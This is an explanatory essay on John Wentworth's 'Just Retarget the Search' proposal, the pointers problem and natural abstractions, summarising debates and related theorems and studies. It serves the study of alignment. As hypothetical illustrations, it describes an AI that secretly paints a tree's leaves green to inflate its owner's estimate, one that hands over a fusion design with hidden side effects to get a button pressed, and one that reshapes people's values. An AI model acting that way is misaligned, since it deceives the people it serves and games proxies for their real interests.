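# Choosing a Target for "Just Retarget the Search": Human Values, the Pointers Problem and Natural Abstractions

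## What does "Just Retarget the Search" need a target for?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Much of its difficulty comes from how people build modern AI. Programmers choose a score for a neural network to do well on, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until the score is good. Nobody writes the network's behaviour by hand or specifies what it aims at, if anything, and good scores in training are usually compatible with several possibilities. Interpretability researchers try to find out which is true by studying what goes on inside trained networks.

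"Just Retarget the Search" is a proposal to write the answer in. The alignment researcher John Wentworth published it in August 2022, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Wentworth had noticed a habit among people who propose alignment schemes: they outline something complicated, remark that it would all work better with great interpretability tools, and go back to the complicated thing. If the great tools existed, Wentworth argued, people could skip the scheme and use the tools to set the AI's goal directly, in three steps:

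1. Identify the AI's own internal concept for whatever people want it to aim at.
2. Identify the AI's internal search process, the part that looks for plans to reach whatever goal it is given.
3. Rewire the search process, or set its input, so that it looks for plans that serve the chosen concept.

The concept in step 1 is the target, and step 3 is the retargeting. An AI has such concepts because it has a world-model, a picture of the world made up of variables and the relations between them, which it uses to predict what will happen. A world-model's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. One world-model might describe a forest in terms of trees and animals, and another in terms of molecules. A target has to be something that the AI's own ontology can describe.

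Wentworth stated two assumptions. The first is that training produces a search process that accepts many different goals. The second is some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many kinds of mind form the same high-level concepts from the same environment, so that the AI would have a concept for at least one usable target. Wentworth granted that either assumption could be false, but did not think this would favour the rival schemes. Without natural abstractions, interpretability might not work, and many of those schemes need it too. Without a retargetable search, the AI might not be very dangerous, though this assumes that dangerous intelligence requires such a search, which nobody has shown.

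### The search, and its outermost call

The idea that a trained network might itself run a search comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because its designer searched for a way to do that, but the cap runs no search itself, so it is not an optimizer.

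Many readers of the 2022 proposal took "search" to mean generating candidate plans more or less at random and discarding the bad ones. Wentworth answered them in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (15 August 2022) with the example of someone planning a trip to the grocery store. There are a dozen stores around, so the choice of store can wait. The planner's calendar is tight, so they look for a free slot first. Frozen food has to go straight into the freezer, so the slot should come just before going home, probably late in the day. The planner then picks whichever store is nearby. Each step rules out many possible trips at once, without the planner ever comparing complete trips.

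Someone with a tight calendar could start the same way when planning a workout or an evening at the cinema. Wentworth argues that such rules of thumb depend heavily on the planner's circumstances and only weakly on the goal, so one planning process can serve many goals. He therefore defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that scores well on that goal.

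Wentworth argues, following Hubinger and colleagues, that training would produce a general planner mainly because training favours compact solutions, and one such planner takes up less room in a network than a separate routine for every task. Planning also creates smaller planning problems, such as finding the free slot, and a planner that accepts any goal can call itself to solve them. Ivan Vendrov, who had earlier argued against expecting inner search, replied that the post had shifted his view substantially, but he rejected the argument from compactness. He reasoned that if compact solutions left most of a network's parameters free to vary, people should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 ten- or a hundredfold, but in practice they could shrink it only by about a factor of two before performance fell off badly.

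Later work gives some direct evidence that search can arise in training. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a network trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. It reports that researchers could decode plans from the network's internal state, and that the network formed these plans in a way that suggests search. This is weaker evidence that a network's search would accept a different goal, because a Sokoban player has the same goal in every level.

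Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, doubted in the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that the systems people should worry about would work this way. He argued that search takes a lot of computation compared with rules of thumb, and that a model that weighs ten plans, or a million, may do most of its optimization when it generates those plans, so changing the goal it uses to rank them would not fix much. Wentworth replied that a general-purpose search can produce its own rules of thumb for a new goal by dropping most of the constraints and solving the easier problem first. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a guide to which way to explore.

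Another commenter illustrated the worry with the chess program Stockfish. Its search could in principle take a new goal, such as keeping as many pawns as possible. But its shortcuts for judging positions and its table of solved endgames are both designed for winning, so somebody would have to replace them. By the same reasoning, an AI retargeted at human values might be much worse at serving them than at doing what it was trained to do. One participant accepted this for specialised systems but replied that most of the catastrophic risk will come from general ones. That seems right, but it leaves open how much skill a general system would lose when retargeted.

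Shah and Wentworth were also picturing different kinds of AI. Shah had in mind an AI that is itself a search, with one fixed goal built into everything it does, while Wentworth had in mind one that contains a search and calls on it repeatedly with different goals. Shah pointed out that some part of Wentworth's AI must be deciding what to search for from moment to moment. He asked whether retargeting means replacing that part with a fixed concept. He also asked why, if the AI would still function after that, training had not already done the same thing with a fixed concept of reward.

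Wentworth answered that only the "outermost call" should change. In programming, a call is one use of a routine, and a routine that calls itself produces nested calls. In the grocery example, the outermost call is "get the shopping done", and "find a free slot in the calendar" is a call inside it. If engineers aimed every call at, say, human values, the planner could never find a free slot, because it could no longer treat that as a separate problem. So they would set only the outermost goal and let the search choose whatever subproblems help to reach it.

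Shah then agreed that a trained system could plausibly have this structure, and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. He still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training, with search in a minor role, and was unsure where in such a structure the AI's concepts would be. He also did not think anyone could easily retarget an adult human, even with full ability to read and edit the brain. Wentworth thought this was basically possible, since people already plan for whatever job they happen to get, but said the resulting person would be quite unlike a normal human because they would pursue only a single end and its subgoals.

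### What retargeting leaves unsolved

Hubinger and colleagues divide alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means training on a goal that matches what the programmers want. Inner alignment means getting the trained network to pursue that goal rather than another that scored equally well during training.

They illustrate an inner failure with a network that learns to navigate mazes and is rewarded for reaching a door. The doors are red in every training maze, so a network that looks for doors and one that looks for red things earn the same reward, and training does not favor either. In new mazes with blue doors and various red objects, the network that looks for red things will still navigate competently, but to a red object instead of a door.

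In this case, engineers using retargeting would find the network's concept of a door and set the search on it, so the goal that training had instilled would no longer matter. This is why Wentworth claimed in 2022 that the method completely eliminates the inner alignment problem. In Wentworth's view, other proposals tend to move the hard part of the problem from one black box to another, while this one removes a piece of it. The claim depends on the quality of the tools, however. In the training mazes, the concepts of "door" and "red thing" are active at the same moments, and an engineer who mistook one for the other would reinstall the failure that retargeting was meant to prevent.

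As Wentworth said, the method does nothing for outer alignment. Once the training score no longer matters, outer alignment becomes the question of which concept to aim at. That is easy to answer for a maze, but an AI that acts in the world at large needs a concept that people would be content to see a capable planner pursue single-mindedly. Nearly all the remaining difficulty is in choosing that concept.

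### What a target must satisfy

Wentworth has kept to this plan. *The Plan* (2023) is the fullest statement of it. Researchers first clear up their basic confusions about agency and abstraction so that interpretability works reliably. They then look through the AI's internal concepts for a good target and retarget the search. The update of 31 December 2025, also titled *The Plan*, repeats the outline, says that little has changed over the past few years, and describes it as the median of a range of possible plans. Together, these posts and the one from 2022 set four requirements.

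The target has to be expressible in the AI's internal concepts. Wentworth said in 2022 that specifying it would probably be more like composing it from the AI's concepts, in its "internal concept-language", than picking an item from a list, as the three steps suggest. Finding out which targets are easy to express that way would take a lot of experimentation. The 2023 post says that methods such as ROME, which edits single facts in a language model (for instance, so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome), do not work robustly because the parts of the network they pick out tend to represent several things at once. Wentworth thinks researchers decide in advance what the units of meaning in a network are, when they should be discovering them.

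People also have to be able to recognise the target. After something inside the network is given an English label, somebody still has to check that it matches what a person understands by that label. Wentworth treats this as a problem of translating between the AI's concepts and human ones. He would like the human side written in mathematics or something as exact, arguing that engineers have rarely built anything robust on looser descriptions.

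The target must keep its meaning when the AI's ontology changes. As an AI learns, it may change its basic description of the world, replacing solid objects with atoms and then atoms with quantum fields. If the target was "healthy trees", the new description must still contain something that counts as a tree. Wentworth warned in 2022 that a target could otherwise lose its meaning, and hoped for concepts that stay stable while the levels beneath them change. The same problem comes up during training, since Wentworth expected engineers to retarget the search repeatedly while it was still only partly formed, to avoid the AI becoming misaligned before they retargeted it.

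Finally, an error in the target has to be survivable. Wentworth did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, because a slightly wrong target would mean "game over". Ideally, an AI aimed at roughly the right target would help people correct the remaining error. Wentworth thought retargeting was probably good enough for moderately intelligent systems, which most of the rival schemes were meant for anyway. But the AI still has to be capable enough to carry its target through a change of ontology, and not so capable that a slightly wrong target is fatal.

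How bad a near miss is depends on its shape, which the 2023 post makes precise. Write *v*(*x*) for how good an outcome *x* really is by people's lights, and *u*(*x*) for how well it scores on the target. Suppose the two never differ by more than a small amount ε, for any outcome at all. If the AI picks the outcome *x*\* with the highest *u*, then for every other outcome *y*:

*v*(*x*\*) ≥ *u*(*x*\*) − ε ≥ *u*(*y*) − ε ≥ *v*(*y*) − 2ε

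An approximate target is acceptable if it is off by at most ε for every outcome, because the AI's choice is then within 2ε of the best that people could have had, however hard it searches. A target that is accurate for familiar outcomes but badly wrong for some others is dangerous, because a strong search will also cover those others in looking for high scores. Wentworth's example is the Soviet nail factory. In ordinary production, the number and weight of nails had both tracked useful output well enough. But when planners judged the factory by number, it made huge numbers of useless thumbtacks, and when they switched to weight, it made big useless lumps of metal.

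Wentworth named four candidates in 2022, and left the list open:

- **User intention:** what the person who instructs the AI means it to do.
- **Human mimicry:** acting as a human would act in the AI's place.
- **Corrigibility:** a disposition to help people and accept correction without steering or resisting them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* puts the core of it as a tendency for AIs to let humans change their values.
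- **Human values:** what people care about, which for the most part means things like trees and other people, as they figure in human world-models. What those things correspond to outside the human head is a question that Wentworth calls the pointers problem.

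## Why is it hard to say what human values are about?

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, November 2020) argues that human values are a function of humans' latent variables. A latent variable is a quantity in a world-model that a person or AI infers and does not observe directly. For example, people see light from a tree's leaves and infer whether the tree is healthy. Most of what people care about is latent. They want others to be happy, but what they see is smiles, and people sometimes smile when they are unhappy.

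In 2020 Wentworth considered this the main conceptual barrier to alignment. The one major exception was human mimicry, which mostly has different problems that come from the shortcomings of humans.

### An ideal agent has the problem too

Wentworth replaced the human with an ideal agent from textbook decision theory, which rules out muddled thinking as the cause. The agent's world-model is a set of variables *X*, with arrows running from causes to effects. The agent picks the action *a* that maximises

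E[*u*(*X*) | do(*a*)]

Here *u* is the utility function, which assigns each possible state of the variables a number for how good it is. E is the expected value, the average over all possibilities, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. The notation do(*a*) means that the agent works out what would follow if it brought *a* about, rather than what it could conclude from learning that *a* had happened.

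This agent's values are precise. The difficulty is in the inputs to *u*, because most of the variables in *X* are latent and observations do not fully determine them. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

Some of the inputs are variables that the agent never thinks about. Its model can be a compact set of rules that it applies only when a question comes up, much as a program can define an infinite list and compute only the entries it needs. Utility can work the same way. If *u* is a sum *f*(*X*₁) + *f*(*X*₂) + … and a decision affects only *X*₃, the agent just compares *f*(*X*₃) across its options. In Wentworth's example, someone on another continent can value the happiness of a random person in Mumbai without ever having to estimate it, because their own actions have no predictable effect on it.

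### Actual states and estimates

People value the actual state of things, not their own estimate of it. Wentworth illustrated this in a self-review for LessWrong's *2020 Review*. Suppose someone pays to have their name etched on a plaque that a spacecraft will carry out of the solar system. If the engraver leaves the name off, the customer may never find out, but they would much rather have the name on the plaque.

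So the estimate cannot be what matters. But *u* takes only variables from the agent's own model as input, and some of those may match nothing in the world. A person who values the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for this person. The complete physical state of the world cannot be the input either, since people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. Wentworth therefore called it a "type error", the programming term for giving a function the wrong kind of input, to talk of values actually being satisfied.

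A small calculation shows how far the estimate and the actual state can come apart. Suppose a tree's owner starts out 50% confident that the tree is healthy. Healthy trees look green 90% of the time and sick ones 10% of the time. If the leaves look green, the owner's confidence rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%

and if they do not, it falls to 10%. An AI now acts without telling the owner:

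| What the AI does | Chance that the tree is healthy | Chance that it looks green | Owner's average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Paints the leaves green | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Waters the tree | 80% | 74% | about 69% |
| Cures the tree for certain | 100% | 90% | 82% |

An AI that maximises the owner's estimate paints the leaves green. It would do so even if it could cure the tree for certain, because one in ten healthy trees does not look green.

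The gap comes from the owner's ignorance. An owner who knew about the paint would learn nothing from green leaves and stay at 50%, and one who knew about the watering would be at 80% on average. But filling in the table also requires knowing the tree's actual health, and the AI's own model might have no variable for that. It might instead track water pressure, sugar flow and fungus in the roots, and still predict the tree's future better than the owner can. Several combinations of these variables might match the owner's use of "healthy" on ordinary trees but disagree on a hollow oak with a full green crown.

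This is the pointers problem. Given a latent variable in one world-model, we want to know which function of which variables, if any, corresponds to it in the environment or in another world-model. We also need to define "corresponds" precisely enough that people could turn the answer into an objective for an AI. Wentworth chose the name because people experience their latent variables as pointers to real things rather than as parts of a model.

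Some of these pointers, such as "ghost" and "perpetual motion machine", don't refer to anything real. "Tree" does seem to refer to something, since trees are a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an observer can learn about other trees by examining one. Wentworth thought that even an alien with a radically different world-model could notice this, which is the hope behind natural abstractions.

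### Why the obvious methods fail

One method is to show people pictures of possible worlds and have them rank the worlds. Suppose one of these worlds contains a little-noticed genocide in an obscure country. Unless the AI already treats genocide as important enough to show, the pictures will look much like those from a world without one, and people will rank the two about equally. If a picture does show mass graves, it is probably a picture of a news broadcast. The AI may then learn that people object to mass graves in the news and so favour worlds where the killing goes unreported, which would be optimising the estimate, as in the painted tree example.

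People could rank the AI's possible actions instead. This would work for ideal reasoners who had accurate world-models and unlimited computing power, and who knew exactly where each action fitted into their model. Real people cannot work out all the consequences of an action, and even if they could, their models may be too inaccurate to give the right answer. Some actions may have no place in their models. Wentworth gives the example of a premodern thinker asked to judge a plan that involves genetic engineering.

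A third method is to infer values from behaviour, but behaviour depends only on the agent's estimates. It also gives no information about things that the agent's choices never affect, such as the happiness of strangers they will never meet. A comment under the post makes the first point exact. Write *o* for what an agent has observed, *a* for its action and *L* for the latent variables, and define a new utility function by averaging the latent variables out:

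*u*′(*o*, *a*) = E[*u*(*o*, *a*, *L*) | *o*, do(*a*)]

An agent that maximises *u*′ makes the same choices as one that maximises *u*, although *u*′ refers only to observations and actions. Someone watching the tree's owner could therefore never tell whether the owner wants a healthy tree or just wants to see certain things. Seeing the owner refuse to paint the leaves would not help, because *u*′ also depends on the owner's actions and can score painting low. An AI that learned *u*′ might still paint the tree in secret.

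The AI faces a problem whichever of the two world-models it uses. *u* makes sense in the human's model, but that model's predictions may be wrong. The AI's own model predicts better, but the inputs to *u* may not exist in it. Jacob Steinhardt had earlier warned that a value function is itself a latent variable in the AI's model, so errors in that model could distort it. Wentworth thought the problem was worse, because the function's inputs are latent variables in the human's model, which AI designers do not get to choose.

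### Are values a function from worlds to numbers?

Wentworth said that, even for an ideal agent, the inputs to human values are the variables in a human's model of the world, not whole worlds. He made this point in May 2022 in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, episode 15 of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. The host, Daniel Filan, had suggested in his notes that values are a function from worlds to real numbers, which Wentworth called sloppy. On that view, values simply rank ways the world could be, and an AI needs only to learn the ranking.

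Filan answered that deferring to an AI would be fine if it had the same function from worlds to numbers as Filan and better probabilities. Wentworth asked how the AI could have a world inside its world-model, when the variables there need not correspond to anything in particular. Filan said that they "kind of correspond to things in the world". Wentworth replied that the natural abstraction hypothesis would be a reason to expect this of some variables, but that assuming an agent maximises expected utility does not guarantee it.

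Filan's argument does hold when the two models share the variables that matter. If the AI had a variable for the tree's health and better evidence about it, the owner should defer to the AI. So the disagreement is about how often the models share those variables.

Earlier in the interview, Wentworth also said that people are bad at reporting what they like, and doubted that anyone who names kale salad as their favourite food is right. This is a separate difficulty that the ideal agent described in 2020 would not have.

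### Understanding and motivation

In a comment on *The Pointers Problem*, AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that a highly capable AI would probably understand English words well, so people could find the variables that match a concept by describing it in English. Wentworth replied that the AI also has to do what people mean. Suppose people train an AI to maximise how often someone presses a button, and that person promises to press it in exchange for a fusion power generator design. The AI may know exactly what the person wants and still hand over a design whose side effects the person will notice only after pressing the button.

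Ngo thought that this was a different problem from that of a child who believes in ghosts, and suggested calling it the motivation problem. An alien might talk with people until it fully shared their concept of happiness, and still not care whether anyone was happy. Ngo added that what counts as a good enough pointer would depend on how the alien's motivation works. A clear sentence would be enough for an alien that obeys any command it understands, but if an alien could acquire human values only through neurosurgery, someone would have to identify a particular cluster of neurons.

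Wentworth answered that in every such case, people have to make sure they have picked out the thing they want and nothing else. This is the pointers problem, and getting the AI to follow the specification is a further task.

Ngo's distinction is useful for retargeting, which resembles the neurosurgery case. Rewiring the search would solve the problem of motivation, but the engineers would still have to find the right concept inside the AI. A good command of English makes the AI more likely to have that concept, but does not tell the engineers where it is. Good English is also weak evidence that the AI uses a word as people do. Another commenter noted that successive theories in physics have used "electricity" for quite different things.

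### Demski's separation of the problems

Wentworth had borrowed the name from posts by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. In January 2021, Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* separated several problems that readers had been running together:

- People lack the processing power to apply their own values to a whole world, so someone has to say what it would mean to apply them better.
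- An AI may need the goal of serving human goals before it has a full description of them.
- Behaviour is compatible with many different sets of values. Demski cites a result by Stuart Armstrong that a preference for simple explanations does not solve this, and can even favour values with the sign reversed.
- The AI may lack the concepts in which people state their values.
- The AI may change people's values to make them easier to satisfy.

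Demski read Wentworth's post as mainly about the missing concepts, with some of the processing-power problem mixed in. Demski's example is depression, which people talk about as one hidden condition behind many symptoms, though many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. People who can think of it only as a single condition might want to get rid of it, while their AI tracks all the links between symptoms but has no variable for depression. The AI should not try to convince people that depression is cured, and it would do a poor job if it relied on their cruder model.

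Wentworth had treated this as a matter of translating between two models. Demski objected that there might be no good translation, in which case the AI should fail gracefully rather than act on the least bad one. Demski proposed that an AI should maximise human values using models that, according to human beliefs, accurately track the things people care about. People can already trust someone else's judgement of a latent variable above their own. For example, most would accept that a psychiatrist who had won a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression could judge how depressed a person is better than they can. They have to believe that the expert's estimate tracks the person's actual condition. If the test were agreement with people's own estimates, the AI would have a reason to fool them.

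In a comment, Wentworth agreed that some version of this seems unavoidable. But it relies heavily on human judgement. A psychiatrist earns trust partly through a record of answers that others could check. If an AI gave answers about a variable that nobody observes, people could only check them against stand-ins for it, such as green leaves, and an AI that was good at producing green leaves would do well on those checks.

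Wentworth and Demski also disagreed about how general a solution could be. Demski doubted that researchers could find a universal method for matching models, and thought they should not impose one, because how to handle a mismatch depends on the preferences of the person being helped. Wentworth expected such a method to exist if it could return an error where there is no match, but agreed that there is no obviously right way to handle the errors.

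Belief in ghosts would be one such error. One commenter saw no difficulty, because a person can want any ghosts that exist to be happy without believing that any do. Demski replied with the example of a society that bases most of its morality, including honesty and hard work, on pleasing the ghosts of its ancestors. If its members learned that there are no ghosts, they might give up those values, keep them without the justification, or reinterpret what it means to please an ancestor. They might not trust their own first reaction, and an AI that treated it as their true values could be making a mistake they would regret.

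### Kosoy's review

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, reviewed the post for the *2020 Review*. Kosoy considered the question important but not very new, since De Blanc had already described an "ontological crisis" in which a single agent changes its ontology. Kosoy thought the main thing missing was that people learn. Their world-models change, so their utility function has to make sense under every hypothesis they might come to believe.

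Kosoy sketched a way to do this. The user starts with a loose model of the world that leaves many details open, and a function *r* gives each state of that model a value. Each more detailed hypothesis has a map *ι* from its states to those of the loose model, so a detailed state *s* has the value *r*(*ι*(*s*)). In the tree example, the loose model contains "healthy" and "sick", and for a hypothesis about cells, *ι* maps each arrangement of cells to one of them. The owner can then learn any amount of biology without changing *r*.

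Like Demski, Kosoy wanted the AI to adopt the user's initial beliefs as well as their utility function, so that running it would be rational from the user's perspective. The AI could still outperform the user because it would have other ways to observe and act. These would include access to a computer, which would in effect let it consider more hypotheses.

This shows that an agent can value latent variables consistently while its picture of the world changes. Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) had already studied agents that never perceive their reward but can estimate it through an experiment, which may have downsides, as when the tree's owner digs up some roots. But each of Kosoy's hypotheses includes the map *ι*. Engineers working with a neural network that has learned its own variables would have to find the map from those variables to "healthy" and "sick",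 which is the pointers problem again.

### What someone retargeting a search would need

A solution to the pointers problem would let engineers start from a latent variable in a human's world model, such as the health of a tree, and get back either a matching expression in the AI's internal variables or an error. The closest match might not be good enough, as with the nail factory.

The hardest requirement may be to distinguish a thing from people's beliefs about it. An AI that predicts people well will probably represent what the tree's owner believes about the tree, as well as anything it represents about the tree itself. As long as nobody is painting leaves, the owner's belief mostly matches the tree's health, much as doors and red things went together in the training mazes, so an engineer could easily pick the belief as the target by mistake. The AI would then paint the leaves to make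 the owner believe the tree is healthy.

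## Would an AI share the concepts that human values are about?

The pointers problem would be much easier if the AI's own variables already included something close to "healthy tree". The natural abstraction hypothesis is a reason to expect this. In the AXRP interview of May 2022, Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three parts:

1. Many kinds of mind that develop in our world end up with roughly the same abstractions.
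2. For the most part, these are the abstractions that humans use.
3. They mostly consist of information that stays relevant at a distance. Little of what is true of one small piece of the world makes any difference far away.

Part of Wentworth's evidence in the interview was how babies learn words. A baby learns the word "apple" after someone shows it an apple and says "apple" once or twice. There are 2ⁿ possible images of *n* bits. A rule for recognising apples must classify each image as an apple or not, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible rules. Each labelled example rules out at most half of the remaining rules, so a learner with no idea what sort of rule to expect would need about 2ⁿ examples. For a photograph, *n* is in the millions. Babies must therefore start with a short list of things that a word could mean.

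This is good evidence that people share concepts before they share words. It is weaker evidence about AI, because babies and adults also share a kind of brain. *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, 2023) makes the same point about psychology in general. Wentworth also granted that a mind can perform well without forming shared concepts. A system could encrypt its inputs, decrypt its outputs, and still behave perfectly. Wentworth guessed that training and evolution favour solutions that keep working when the data or the system's parameters change a little, and that these solutions tend to use natural abstractions.

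Filan, the host, objected that people sometimes use the wrong abstractions and then change their minds. Some biblical texts seem to count whales as fish, and biologists now classify them as mammals. Wentworth replied that people would constantly confuse each other if they used a word that matched no natural abstraction, and that this did not happen with "fish". Words refer to clusters of similar things, and a cluster can be well defined without a sharp edge. Whales are near the edge of both the fish and mammal clusters. Someone studying body shapes still learns more by treating a whale as a fish, but "mammal" works better for most of what interests biologists, such as genes and metabolism.

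That answers Filan's question about language, but vague boundaries are a bigger problem when a concept is the target of a search. A strong search may settle on something near the boundary that people would not count as an example of the concept.

### What survives at a distance

John Wentworth's update for 2025 illustrates the third part of the hypothesis with a gas in a box. Each time two molecules collide, any error in an observer's estimate of their velocities grows by some factor. In the interview, Wentworth said the factor is roughly two for billiard balls. At that rate, thirty collisions multiply an error by about a billion. After a short time, the observer can predict nothing about the gas beyond what follows from the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box, which collisions don't change. This is true for humans, aliens and superintelligences, since none of them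 can measure the starting state perfectly.

The telephone theorem generalises this to chains of variables *X*₁, *X*₂, *X*₃, …, where each variable affects later ones only through the next, as in the children's game of telephone. The mutual information between *X*₁ and *X*ₙ, which measures how much one reveals about the other, cannot rise as *n* grows or fall below zero, so it must level off. Far along the chain, any information about *X*₁ that remains must therefore pass through each step almost perfectly. In the gas, the steps are successive moments, and the energy is information of this kind.

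Chan and colleagues wrote out a full proof, but they objected that the theorem describes only the limit of infinite distance, while most useful concepts are like the speed of a rotating gear, which matters to someone standing a few feet away but is irrelevant in another galaxy. Another reviewer complained that a related theorem needed infinitely many variables and so did not apply to windows, since there are finitely many of them. Wentworth accepted that finite cases were what mattered and that they had turned out harder than expected.

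### When one agent's concept must exist in another's

Natural latents are Wentworth's later and more precise version of the idea, and they do cover finite cases. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same environment. Both models contain two observable variables, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and each has its own latent variable, which may differ from the other's. The paper makes two assumptions:

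- **Agreement on observables:** both models assign the same probability to every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂.
- **Mediation:** in each model, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given the latent. Once an agent knows the latent, seeing *X*₁ reveals nothing more about *X*₂.

Another condition, redundancy, is that an observer could work out the latent from either *X*₁ or *X*₂ alone. A latent is natural if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The theorem is that Alice can guarantee her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

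To prove this, suppose Alice's latent is natural, so that it equals both some *f*₁(*X*₁) and some *f*₂(*X*₂). Given Bob's latent, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are too. But these are the same quantity, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it has a single possible value, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. For the converse, Bob could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent, since each trivially mediates. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each alone, which is the redundancy condition.

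A small example shows what the guarantee leaves out. Let *S*, *A* and *B* be independent fair bits, and let *X*₁ = (*S*, *A*) and *X*₂ = (*S*, *B*). These could be views of a tree from the left and from the right, where *S* is whether the tree is in leaf, *A* is whether there is a nest on the left, and *B* is whether there is one on the right. *S* is natural because each view reveals it and the views have nothing else in common.

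Alice might use (*S*, *A*) as her latent instead. It mediates but is not redundant, because *X*₂ does not contain the bit *A*. Bob might use (*S*, *B*). Their models predict the tree equally well, and anyone who knows Bob's latent can recover *S* but has only a 50% chance of guessing *A*. If Alice's utility depends on the nest on the left, it may not translate into Bob's latent. Bob can still see that nest when he looks from the left, and he may well have a concept for it, but the theorem does not guarantee that he does.

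Natural latents do not always exist. Take the tree from the previous section, and suppose each branch looks green with 90% probability if the tree is healthy and 10% if it is sick, independently of the other branches. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two of the branches. Every combination of colours can occur, so only a constant is certain to have the same value when computed from either branch. The branches are correlated, but they have no exact natural latent. Health mediates between them, but an observer who sees only one branch is still about 0.47 bits uncertain about the tree's health (a fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty).

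Wentworth and Lorell prove that the theorem tolerates small errors, and they recommend grouping many observations into two large ones, which makes the errors smaller. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are fifteen branches each, the majority colour on one side is misleading for only about one tree in 30,000, so health is very nearly natural. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of a thousand and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The two results usually agree. The theorem then implies that once the coin's bias is known, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty remain about the first batch's majority.

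The tree example also shows a difficulty in choosing a target. "Most of the branches are green" is very nearly a natural latent too, and the paper shows that two natural latents over the same observables carry the same information. On ordinary trees, an engineer therefore can't use the theorem to tell whether a variable inside the AI stands for health or greenness. Painting the leaves can change greenness without changing health, but the probabilities that the agents agreed on then no longer hold.

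Agreement on observables is also a strong assumption, since an AI's usefulness comes largely from predicting better than people do. The paper requires agreement only about *X*₁ and *X*₂, which makes the assumption plausible for familiar trees. It is much less plausible for a plan involving technology nobody has seen.

### Do trained networks converge?

The theorem establishes when a translation must exist, but not whether neural networks form the concepts that people have, so researchers have to test this empirically. The best-known evidence comes from Huh and colleagues, who proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises the hypothesis as the claim that increasingly capable models converge toward a shared statistical representation of the world, despite differences in architecture, training data and type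 of input.

The main measure behind this is neighbour overlap. Researchers give two models the same items, such as pictures to one and their captions to the other. For each item, they list the ten or so other items that each model represents most similarly to it, then count how many are on both lists. With ten neighbours among a thousand items, unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues found that more capable models overlap more.

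*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but says that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only when similarity is measured by neighbour overlap. The dispute is mostly about global measures, which compare the whole arrangement of items at once. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that making networks deeper or wider can by itself raise similarity scores. They corrected for this with a permutation test, which shuffles the data to estimate the score expected by chance. After the correction, the convergence on global measures largely disappeared. Items still had similar neighbours across models, but the distances between those neighbours were not similar.

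The most recent reply, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), argues that global convergence remains an open question, drawing on dozens of pretrained vision and language models and thousands of runs of theoretical ones. Gröger and colleagues had corrected the highest score over all pairs of layers, and the paper shows that this step could have removed the effect. Another group had found that neighbour overlap drops sharply on larger sets of items, and had taken this as evidence that models share only coarse structure. The drop occurs partly because the ten nearest items in a larger set are closer together, which makes matching them a harder test.

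*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) objects that the evidence for convergence rests almost entirely on similarity scores computed over whole datasets, which don't measure what the models do with their representations. The study found that hard problems made language models' representations more alike, although one would expect them to be most alike where the models represent the world successfully. It also found that models could share information relevant to a task without using it.

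The evidence from small networks is also mixed. Chan and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda in which networks learned to combine the elements of mathematical groups. The networks learned different representations, and in different orders, even when they had the same architecture and were trained on the data in the same order.

The evidence for shared neighbourhoods is good, but the evidence for anything stronger is disputed. Shared neighbourhoods are not enough for retargeting, because two models can both group a photograph of an oak with other oaks and still classify the hollow oak with a full green crown differently.

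The agreement may also come from the training data rather than the structure of the world, since nearly all these models learned from photographs that people took and text that people wrote. In that case, an AI trained in the same way would still have concepts that resemble human ones, but an AI that learned mostly from its own experiments might not.

### Do abstractions depend on the observer?

Martín Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, raised a related worry with Wentworth. People find pressure a useful concept because they care about large-scale patterns. An agent that cared about the exact position of one molecule would have no use for the concept, since knowing the pressure wouldn't help it locate that molecule.

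Wentworth replied that the agent has less choice than this suggests, because the collisions would prevent it from predicting the molecule's later position any better than pressure, temperature and volume allow, unless it could measure the starting state with extreme precision. Soto then turned from the agent's goals to its senses, arguing that what an agent can measure determines which summaries are useful to it, and that agents with different senses may need different ones. Wentworth agreed.

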